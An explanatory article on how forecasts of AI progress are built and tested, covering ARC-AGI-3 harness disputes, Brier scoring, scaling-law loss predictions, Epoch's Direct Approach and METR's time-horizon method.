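# The scientific status of forecasts of AI progress and AI risk

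## What an AI forecast is made of and how a forecast is tested

Forecasts of AI progress and AI risk are statements about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. Some are about quantities engineers can measure within weeks, such as a model's error at the end of its training. Others are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as humans across most or all cognitive work, will arrive, or how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction tournaments, extend measured trends, and build models of computing power and investment. Governments and companies plan around the results. Forecasts usually reach the public as a year or a percentage, without any indication of how much they have been tested.

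Even a number that looks like a plain measurement can depend on a decision. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of AI, published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small puzzle games without instructions.

Both cases used the same model and games but different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what input the model receives and what information it retains from one move to the next. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness turns on features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

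Astra scored either 63% or 100%, depending on whether the memory features count as part of the system under test. Someone has to decide that, because running the games again can't settle it. Suppose a forecaster had said in March 2026, when the best score was below 1%, that an AI system would pass 90% by the first week of September. That forecast would have been wrong with the Standard harness and right with the Provider Adapter.

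### Data, method and rules

A forecast consists of data, a formal method and interpretive rules. The data are observations, and the formal method is the calculation that the forecaster runs on them. The interpretive rules turn the data into a forecast or define what counts as the predicted event, and they are conventions rather than measurements.

The data in ARC-AGI-3 are logs of every move in every game. The method is a formula from the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If a reference human needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. For example, an AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count more, and the final score is an average over all the games.

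The rules are easy to miss because some of them sit inside the formula. Why square the ratio? Without the square the same AI would earn 10%. ARC Prize squared it to punish trial and error, which is a sensible reason, but it is a choice. So is the reference human. At launch this was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and an AI got no credit for beating that person. In the April revision of the paper the reference became a player near the middle of those who finished the level, and an AI could earn some credit for being faster. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, stood at 0.25% in the first version and 0.50% in the second, and moved from third place to first. (GPT 5.4 went down, from 0.26% to 0.20%, so a more lenient reference player cannot be the whole explanation.)

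These rules produce a score, but a forecast needs more than that. The best score with the minimal interface was 30.2% in July 2026 and 62.7% in September. A straight line through those two points, which is a crude but formal method, reaches 100% before the end of the year. Reading 100% as "AGI" would be a further interpretive rule, and ARC Prize rejects it because the games have fixed mechanics and closed goals. The foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI". This is a concern about construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the thing it is named after.

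The definition of AGI is also a rule. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term mainly for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other.

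### Rules that outsiders can check

Measurements in other fields also depend on interpretive rules. Reading a temperature from the height of a mercury column assumes that mercury expands evenly as it warms, and nobody can check that assumption without another way of measuring temperature. Physicists solved this problem by comparing thermometers filled with different substances and tying the scale to theory. So containing interpretive rules doesn't discredit an AI forecast. The rules should be judged by whether the forecaster fixed them before seeing the result, whether other people can check them, and whether they have held up under attempts to refute them.

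ARC Prize's harness rule has a mixed record. In its April paper, ARC Prize promised that the official leaderboard "will not use a harness", on the ground that a future AGI would need no outside help. In July 2026, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI pointed out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official set-up did have software around the model. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

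François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that harnesses made for the benchmark are still off limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He said general settings that any customer can switch on are acceptable if testers report them along with the cost. By September ARC Prize was publishing both numbers.

This looks more like the repair of a faulty test than a company persuading the tester to raise its score, since erasing a model's reasoning after every move is a strange way to test learning, and the human players kept theirs. ARC Prize also kept publishing the older, minimal-interface score. Still, a forecaster who had relied on the April rules would have had to argue about which score counted. Departures from the rules can also be less visible. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 a run, but each of the twelve Astra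 runs in its results table cost more than $17,000.

Anyone can read the testing code and watch replays of games, but outsiders cannot inspect the 55 semi-private games behind the headline scores, which ARC Prize withholds so that developers cannot train on them. The policy also calls for a single run, so scores are not averaged and small differences are hard to trust. With the Standard harness, for example, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and 17.5% with a little reasoning, an odd order that could be noise. The gap between the harnesses is too large to be plausibly explained by noise. Across six levels of reasoning effort, the Standard scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the Provider Adapter scores from 96.7% to 99.9%.

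### Could the forecast have failed?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be able to fail. The forecast "An AI system will score above 90% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, with the Standard harness, by 31 December 2026, according to ARC Prize's leaderboard" can fail because it has resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a forecasting question is declared answered. "AI will transform society" has no such criteria and rules out nothing in particular.

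Good criteria specify the source as well as the event. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's embargoed draft for journalists listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed it as 99.9%. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's table, at different levels of reasoning effort, so a question about whether Astra would score 99% must specify in advance which figure counts.

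Popper's demand is easy to meet, though, because a forecast that could fail may still have been very unlikely to. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo builds her account of evidence on this point. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) counts a claim as having passed a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it, had it been false. The formal version, which she developed with Aris Spanos, requires that the data agree with the claim and that the test would, with very high probability, have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

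The second condition matters most. Suppose someone claims to be good at predicting the answers to yes-or-no questions about AI and gets five out of five right. If each answer was equally likely to be yes or no, a person with no talent would do this one time in 32, so the record is decent evidence of talent. Now suppose each question asked whether something dramatic would happen within a month, and such things happen 5% of the time. A person who answers "no" to everything gets all five right with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the same record is almost no evidence of talent.

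*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* points out that severity converges as the data grow only if the threshold for passing depends on the sample size. What counts as a "very high" probability, and so how strict a test is, is therefore partly a convention too. Mayo's account also distinguishes well-tested claims from merely probable ones, which is useful for judging AI forecasts. For example, AI systems in 2036 will very probably do things that today's cannot, but we would learn very little about a forecaster's skill by confirming that prediction in 2036.

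### Scoring probabilities

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong, so probabilities have to be scored over many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. Philosophers disagree about what a probability means for an event that can happen only once, but we can still count how often the events in a large set of forecasts happened.

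The usual summary is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the forecast probability, square the difference, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast, *o* the outcome and *N* the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who gives 50% to everything scores 0.25. The example below compares two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, on five invented questions about the coming year.

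| Question | Outcome | Ada | Squared error | Ben | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory releases its next flagship model | 1 | 20% | 0.64 | 70% | 0.09 |
| It publishes the model's weights | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| The top score on a benchmark doubles | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| A parliament passes an AI bill | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.09 |
| A chip maker stops production | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
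| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.16** | | **0.042** |

Ada is perfectly calibrated, because she gave 20% five times and one of the five events happened. Her Brier score of 0.16 also beats the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. But she knew only how often questions of this sort turn out "yes", so she gave the model release and the chip maker's collapse the same probability, and nobody could use her forecasts to plan.

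A baseline is a simple rule that a forecast must beat to show skill. A common measure of skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. Against the rule of always forecasting 50%, Ada's skill is 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 0.36. Against a rule that gives every question the base rate of 20%, her skill is zero and Ben's is about 0.74. The choice of baseline is therefore another interpretive rule, and it is easy to find a baseline that makes a forecaster look good. For AI progress, "nothing changes" is a very weak baseline and much easier to beat than "the trend continues". Anyone who expected any progress at all on ARC-AGI-3 after March 2026 would have beaten "nothing changes".

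Five questions are far too few to tell which forecaster is better. If the parliament had passed its bill and the laboratory had released nothing, Ada would still have scored 0.16, but Ben's score would have worsened to 0.202, putting him behind her.

### New data and other people

A model with enough adjustable parts can fit any past data. An out-of-sample test avoids this problem by comparing the forecast with data that were not used to make it. Those data can be older than the forecast. Mayo's chapter *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2020) gives the standard example that astronomers had long known Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, and the drift was still strong evidence for Einstein's general relativity. On this view, data can test a hypothesis as long as nobody used them to construct or select it. That is hard to guarantee for AI, because most people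 who build a model of progress have already seen the charts it should reproduce. Publishing a forecast before the outcome removes this doubt.

ARC Prize ran its own small out-of-sample test before launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that success with harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. The example supports a slightly weaker conclusion, since neither game is among the three the paper lists as targets. It shows that the gains were uneven across games, which is reason enough to distrust a score on games the builders had studied.

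Independent replication guards against a different problem, which is that the person who made the forecast or ran the test may have made mistakes or had a stake in the answer. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that ARC Prize's software held its models back, and its July experiment used public games. ARC Prize had, if anything, the opposite interest. Its September runs, on a newer model and on semi-private games, found the same effect and a larger one. That is much better evidence than either result alone. For forecasts of AGI this kind of checking is scarce: Sarma and colleagues found that outside researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, look for coding errors in them or vary their assumptions. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and the four human authors checked and revised it.)

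### Failed, passed, or not yet scored

A forecast has failed when its date or event has arrived and the outcome contradicts it, or when a series of probabilities scores worse than a sensible baseline. For example, ARC Prize staff expected before launch that even an AI system able to solve the games would still need more actions than a person. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The expectation hardly counts as a formal forecast, since it had no date or probability, but it was specific enough for this result to contradict it.

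When a forecast comes true, how strongly that supports it depends on how easily it could have failed. The April paper also predicted "significant progress on harness innovation" in 2026. This came true: TNW reports that the chip maker Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3. But the prediction set no threshold for "significant", and prize money was on offer, so it was very unlikely to fail. Some forecasts also help cause the outcome they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target for the semiconductor industry, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

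Most forecasts of AGI belong to neither group. Sarma and colleagues note that no AGI forecast has resolved in a way that would let anyone measure calibration, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. They find that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved toward earlier dates. They rate this shift a robust signal, but explicitly for its consistency and independence, not for predictive accuracy.

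Waiting does not always settle a forecast. TNW reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9%, while ARC Prize's founders declined to. A prediction of "AGI in 2026" that didn't specify what would count as AGI has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted, and may never be.

Clear criteria would fix that, but the evidence would still come in slowly. One forecaster might give a precisely defined AGI a 2% chance of arriving each year, and another might give it 0.5%. The first forecast implies an 82% chance of ten years without AGI, and the second implies 95%. The yearly estimates differ by a factor of four, but ten years without AGI would favour the second forecaster by a factor of less than 1.2.

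## Predicting a model's training loss before it is trained

Of all AI forecasts, predictions of a language model's training loss come closest to a laboratory experiment. Loss is easy to measure, and the formula that links it to computing power has few adjustable constants. Developers also learn within months whether a prediction was right, while a forecast of AGI may take decades to check.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, measured in nats. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to reduce this average. The loss can't reach zero on ordinary text, because most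 sentences could reasonably continue in several ways.

### The power law

The standard formula is

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

Here C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute. The term a·C^(−b) is the excess loss above c, where a sets its size and b sets how fast it shrinks as C grows. Subtracting c and taking logarithms gives log(L − c) = log a − b·log C, a straight line that a forecaster can extend.

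Suppose a laboratory trains three small models and measures the losses in the first three rows below. All the numbers are invented.

| Compute (arbitrary units) | Loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.95 | 0.25 |
| 100,000,000 (forecast) | 1.825 | 0.125 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 1.00 and the next lowers it by 0.50. If each further hundredfold increase lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, the remaining reductions add up to 0.50. So c is 1.70, a is 2 and b is about 0.15. The forecast loss for a model trained with 10,000 times the compute of the largest small run is 1.825.

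Without c, this forecast would be too low. A power law without c, drawn through the last two small runs, gives 1.46, which is below the irreducible loss. The same problem occurs with real models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used small models from a public family to predict the losses of its three largest members on a standard set of passages. The average error was 22.0% without an irreducible term and 5.9% with one. On a second version of the family, the term helped less, reducing the error from 22.1% to 10.2%.

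Nothing guarantees that the line stays straight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, notes that the slope differs between experimental settings and calls the law a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

### The GPT-4 forecast and an open repeat

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test. OpenAI fitted the formula above to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It then predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training started and used no partial results. According to the report, the fitted curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

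OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered the forecasts before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

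OpenAI made the forecasts before it knew the outcomes, and the failure on one group of problems shows that they could be wrong. But outsiders could check very little. OpenAI withheld the model's size, compute, data and training method, and the charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The report gives no numerical error for the loss forecast. OpenAI also published the forecasts and results together, and claimed success only for "some aspects" of performance, so readers can't tell how many other forecasts it tried.

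Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has since tested such a forecast. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of its models, Marin pre-registered a forecast for a run of 10²³ FLOP and predicted the final loss within 0.2%, using runs about 300 times smaller. Marin has released the models, the training recipe and the data behind its charts, so outsiders can inspect the test.

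*Meta Models* (2026) compares Marin's forecast for its seven largest runs with a baseline, a standard fit to the smaller runs. Marin's forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average and the baseline missed by 0.149, about eight times as much, so a poor forecast could have failed this test.

The approach also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data and then forecast the loss of five models trained afterwards, with up to 113 times as much compute. The largest error was 0.66%.

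### How researchers corrected the laws

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues started this line of work for language models with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute. They also concluded that as compute grows, developers should enlarge the model much faster than the data. Developers who followed this mistaken advice trained their models on too little data for their size.

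In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the company DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They used this result to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each parameter. Their equation separates the two sources of excess loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data.

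*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced the disagreement between the two careful teams to details such as how to count parameters and how to tune the training settings. The paper's own experiments suggest that tuning matters most. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each small model, they found no reliable scaling law. They found a rough law with 64 combinations and an accurate one only with 256. A scaling law describes well-tuned models, so a laboratory that tunes its small runs badly will carry the resulting errors into its predictions for larger models.

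Hoffmann's equation then needed a correction too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they recovered about 240 runs from a chart in the paper, using the position and colour of each dot. Their fit to these runs differed from the published one:

| | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's fit | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 | about 70 |
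| Besiroglu's fit | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 | about 20 |

The published equation implied a different ratio of training tokens to parameters from the 20 to 1 that Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla. Its confidence interval for the exponent that governs model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed that these problems arose because the fitting program averaged errors instead of summing them and so stopped too early. Rounding in the published paper made the fit worse.

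The main finding survived, because Hoffmann's two other methods had also given about 20 tokens per parameter. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later extracted the data from the chart again and confirmed that model size and data should grow together, but found that the interval should have been more than forty times wider. Few AI forecasts have been tested in a comparable way, with outsiders finding a mistake, the original team explaining it, and a later analysis confirming the correction.

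The two equations predict surprisingly similar losses. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, Hoffmann's gives 1.92 nats and Besiroglu's gives 1.97. But the optimal amounts of data calculated from them differ by a factor of more than three. Loss changes slowly with compute, so a small error in loss can correspond to a large error in compute. In the invented example above, an error of 0.02 nats in the final forecast corresponds to a change in compute by a factor of 2.7.

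In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured this problem on four published sets of runs. They searched for equations that fitted the data at least as well as the one from the standard procedure, and extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The equations' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread was due to the standard procedure not finding the best fit. But on a synthetic dataset, the estimates from two equations within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. A forecaster can therefore predict the next model's loss correctly and still have little idea how much compute a much lower loss would take.

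### From loss to useful ability

Companies and governments want to know whether a language model can write software or answer medical questions, and its loss is an imperfect guide to that. Models with the same training data and the same loss tend to have similar abilities, and Lourie and colleagues rely on this regularity in their 2026 experiments. But a forecaster can't use it to work out which ability will appear at which loss.

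The most direct count comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined results on 46 common downstream tasks, the tests of ability that developers give a model after training. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it fell as models improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend.

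Even a clear trend found at one laboratory may not hold at another. Two groups of researchers tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One group's results followed a clear trend, while the other's rose and fell. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data looked better. The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it may not apply to others, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice.

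Some of the irregularity comes from how tests convert probabilities into scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. Suppose a small model assigns 10% to the right answer and at most 8% to each wrong answer, so it gets the question right. A larger model assigns 20% to the right answer but 25% to one wrong answer, so it gets the question wrong. The score falls from one to zero even though the probability of the right answer has doubled. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

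All-or-nothing marking also makes steady progress on each token look like a leap in test scores. If an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right with probability 80% succeeds 11% of the time. Raising that probability to 90% raises the success rate to 35%. A different metric can remove some of these leaps, but Lourie and colleagues note that others persist whichever metric researchers choose.

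This helps explain why OpenAI's HumanEval forecast was accurate. The company predicted the logarithm of a pass rate, which changes smoothly, and used problems that the smaller models solved at least occasionally. The same report includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have given the wrong answer.

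Marin uses a two-step forecast to get around the marking problem. It first predicts how much probability a model will give to correct answers, then converts this into a test score with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. The first step is necessary because models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP score near chance on Marin's tests, even while the probability they give to correct answers improves steadily. Two-step forecasts have had mixed results so far. In a test on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, they came within 2 percentage points of the actual score on four tasks and missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others. That is accurate enough to help a developer plan, but much less accurate than the best forecasts of loss.

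Averaging over many tasks or kinds of text usually gives smoother curves, but it hides the differences between them, which may be what a forecaster most wants to know. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that clean overall trends in loss hide gaps between different kinds of text.

### From a loss curve to a date

In February 2023 the research institute Epoch AI used scaling laws for a much bolder forecast, an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains Epoch's method, called the Direct Approach, through a game in which a judge reads a scientific text and has to decide whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge needs.

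Excess loss gives a rough idea of how much text a judge needs to tell human writing from a model's. It equals the evidence that an average token provides to a judge who reasons perfectly. Starting from even odds, the judge needs ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence to become 90% sure. Besiroglu's equation gives a model like Chinchilla an excess loss of 0.157 nats per token, so the judge needs about 14 tokens. Hoffmann's equation gives 0.227, which reduces the number to about 10. The two equations differ by less than 3% on total loss but by 45% on excess loss, because they give different estimates of the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe directly.

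So far the forecast rests on a fitted, tested law and some probability theory. Epoch then adds an interpretive judgement, that a model is as competent as a human if an evaluator can't tell their work apart. Experiments on loss can show how closely a model imitates scientific text, but not that it could do the research behind the text. Perfect imitation would arguably require that ability, since a convincing results section has to contain plausible results, though plausible results needn't be true and checking them takes work outside the text.

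Epoch also set two other numbers by judgement. The first is a "slowdown factor", which multiplies the amount of text because human judges are slower than perfect ones. Epoch proposed an experiment to measure this factor but used an estimate in the forecast. The second is how much text counts as enough, which Epoch set at roughly the length of a scientific paper.

These choices greatly affect the compute estimate. With Besiroglu's exponents, the excess loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.178) when model and data grow together in the best ratio. Raising the slowdown factor tenfold allows ten times as much excess loss, which reduces the necessary compute by a factor of 10^(1/0.178), or about 400,000. Measuring loss more precisely could not make up for an uncertainty of that size. The calculation also assumes that the law holds far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

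Epoch converted its compute estimate into dates by adding projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic efficiency. The efficiency projection started from the rate of progress in computer vision, a different branch of AI. Together, these gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Epoch regards its compute estimate as an upper bound, because AI might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly, or transform society by another route.

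No such transformation had happened by the end of 2025. A forecast of 10% made that the likely outcome, so it is almost no evidence for or against the method. Besiroglu's correction of the Chinchilla equation moves the forecast dates earlier, according to a summary of Convergence Analysis' post. Better data can therefore change the forecast, but the slowdown factor and the rule about competence mostly determine it.

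## How METR turns task results into a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems' abilities directly rather than inferring them from loss. It gives the systems software tasks and compares the results with how long the same tasks take people. Its measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Time horizons become a forecast only when someone extrapolates from a series of them, but even measuring one depends on several rules of interpretation.

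METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon describe how difficult a task is, and that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can work alone for two hours.

### Tasks, people and runs

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR 2026). The enlarged suite has 66 very short software actions, 157 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five machine-learning research problems. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that checks whether the answer passes.

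METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and times them. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

METR has no valid human completion time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. These tasks tend to be the harder ones. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, so the time horizons of the strongest systems depend heavily on estimates.

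METR then has each AI system attempt every task several times, currently six, using software that gives the system tools and manages its steps. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. The calculation does not use the system's release date, so the method does not build in the growth that appears when METR later plots horizons against dates.

### From runs to a curve

For each system, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones. Its equation is

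log-odds of success = α − β·log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. They are zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. The constant α reflects how capable the system is, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR's program finds the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

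The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero. Setting α − β·log₂(t) = 0 gives

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386. Solving for t again gives

t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.386)/β) = t₅₀ · 2^(−1.386/β)

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio between them is 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41, and α is about 3.3. With these two constants, the curve gives a probability for a task of any length:

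| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The curve is quite flat. Each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by only a third, so small changes to the fit can move the 50% point by hours. The flatness also makes high reliability look very distant. The same equation puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which is not a credible estimate. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, explains in a note for METR (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

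A model's chance of success on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It may therefore be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail at a particular two-hour task, and a user can't determine which from the horizon.

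METR estimates the uncertainty by randomly resampling its data many times and refitting the curve each time. It resamples the families of similar tasks first, then the tasks within each family, then the runs of each task. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the "true" value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

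### Rules that change the result

Alexander Barry tested many of METR's modelling choices in a note for METR (March 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) re-examined the human times. The table combines their results with the Opus 4.5 example and a figure from Kwa.

| METR's rule | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
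| 50% success | 80% success | Opus 4.5 falls from 4 h 49 min to 27 min |
| Tasks in large families count for less | All tasks count equally | Horizons change by less than 10% |
| Use public and private tasks | Use private tasks only | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min; most others change by 5–10% |
| Geometric mean of human times | Arithmetic mean | Average task times rise by about 25% |
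| Ignore failed human attempts | Take them into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Logistic curve | Other reasonable curves | Recent 50% horizons fall by up to 35%; 80% horizons rise by up to 100% |

To keep near-duplicate tasks from dominating the result, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

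METR finds very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons, but Kwa cautions that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. The fitted curve has only two constants, so a change in results on some tasks shifts the whole curve. A system that improves on tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curves. Its program had been subtracting a penalty proportional to β² from the measure of fit, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong system passes most tasks in the suite, so its 50% point lies near the long end, where few tasks constrain the curve. Flattening the curve moved that point to longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier systems less. METR found and published the error itself, and anyone can rerun the analysis because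 the code and data are public.

Barry found a related problem that the fix did not remove. AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible, so the program flattens the whole curve to accommodate them. He took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A measure of ability should not fall when a system does better, and here it fell by a quarter. (The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, which is the direction one would expect.)

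Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. It often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Opus 4.6 has a shorter horizon on private tasks alone, almost entirely because this excludes a handful of public machine-learning problems on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6. Those few tasks accounted for nearly five hours of Opus 4.6's horizon. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation problems.

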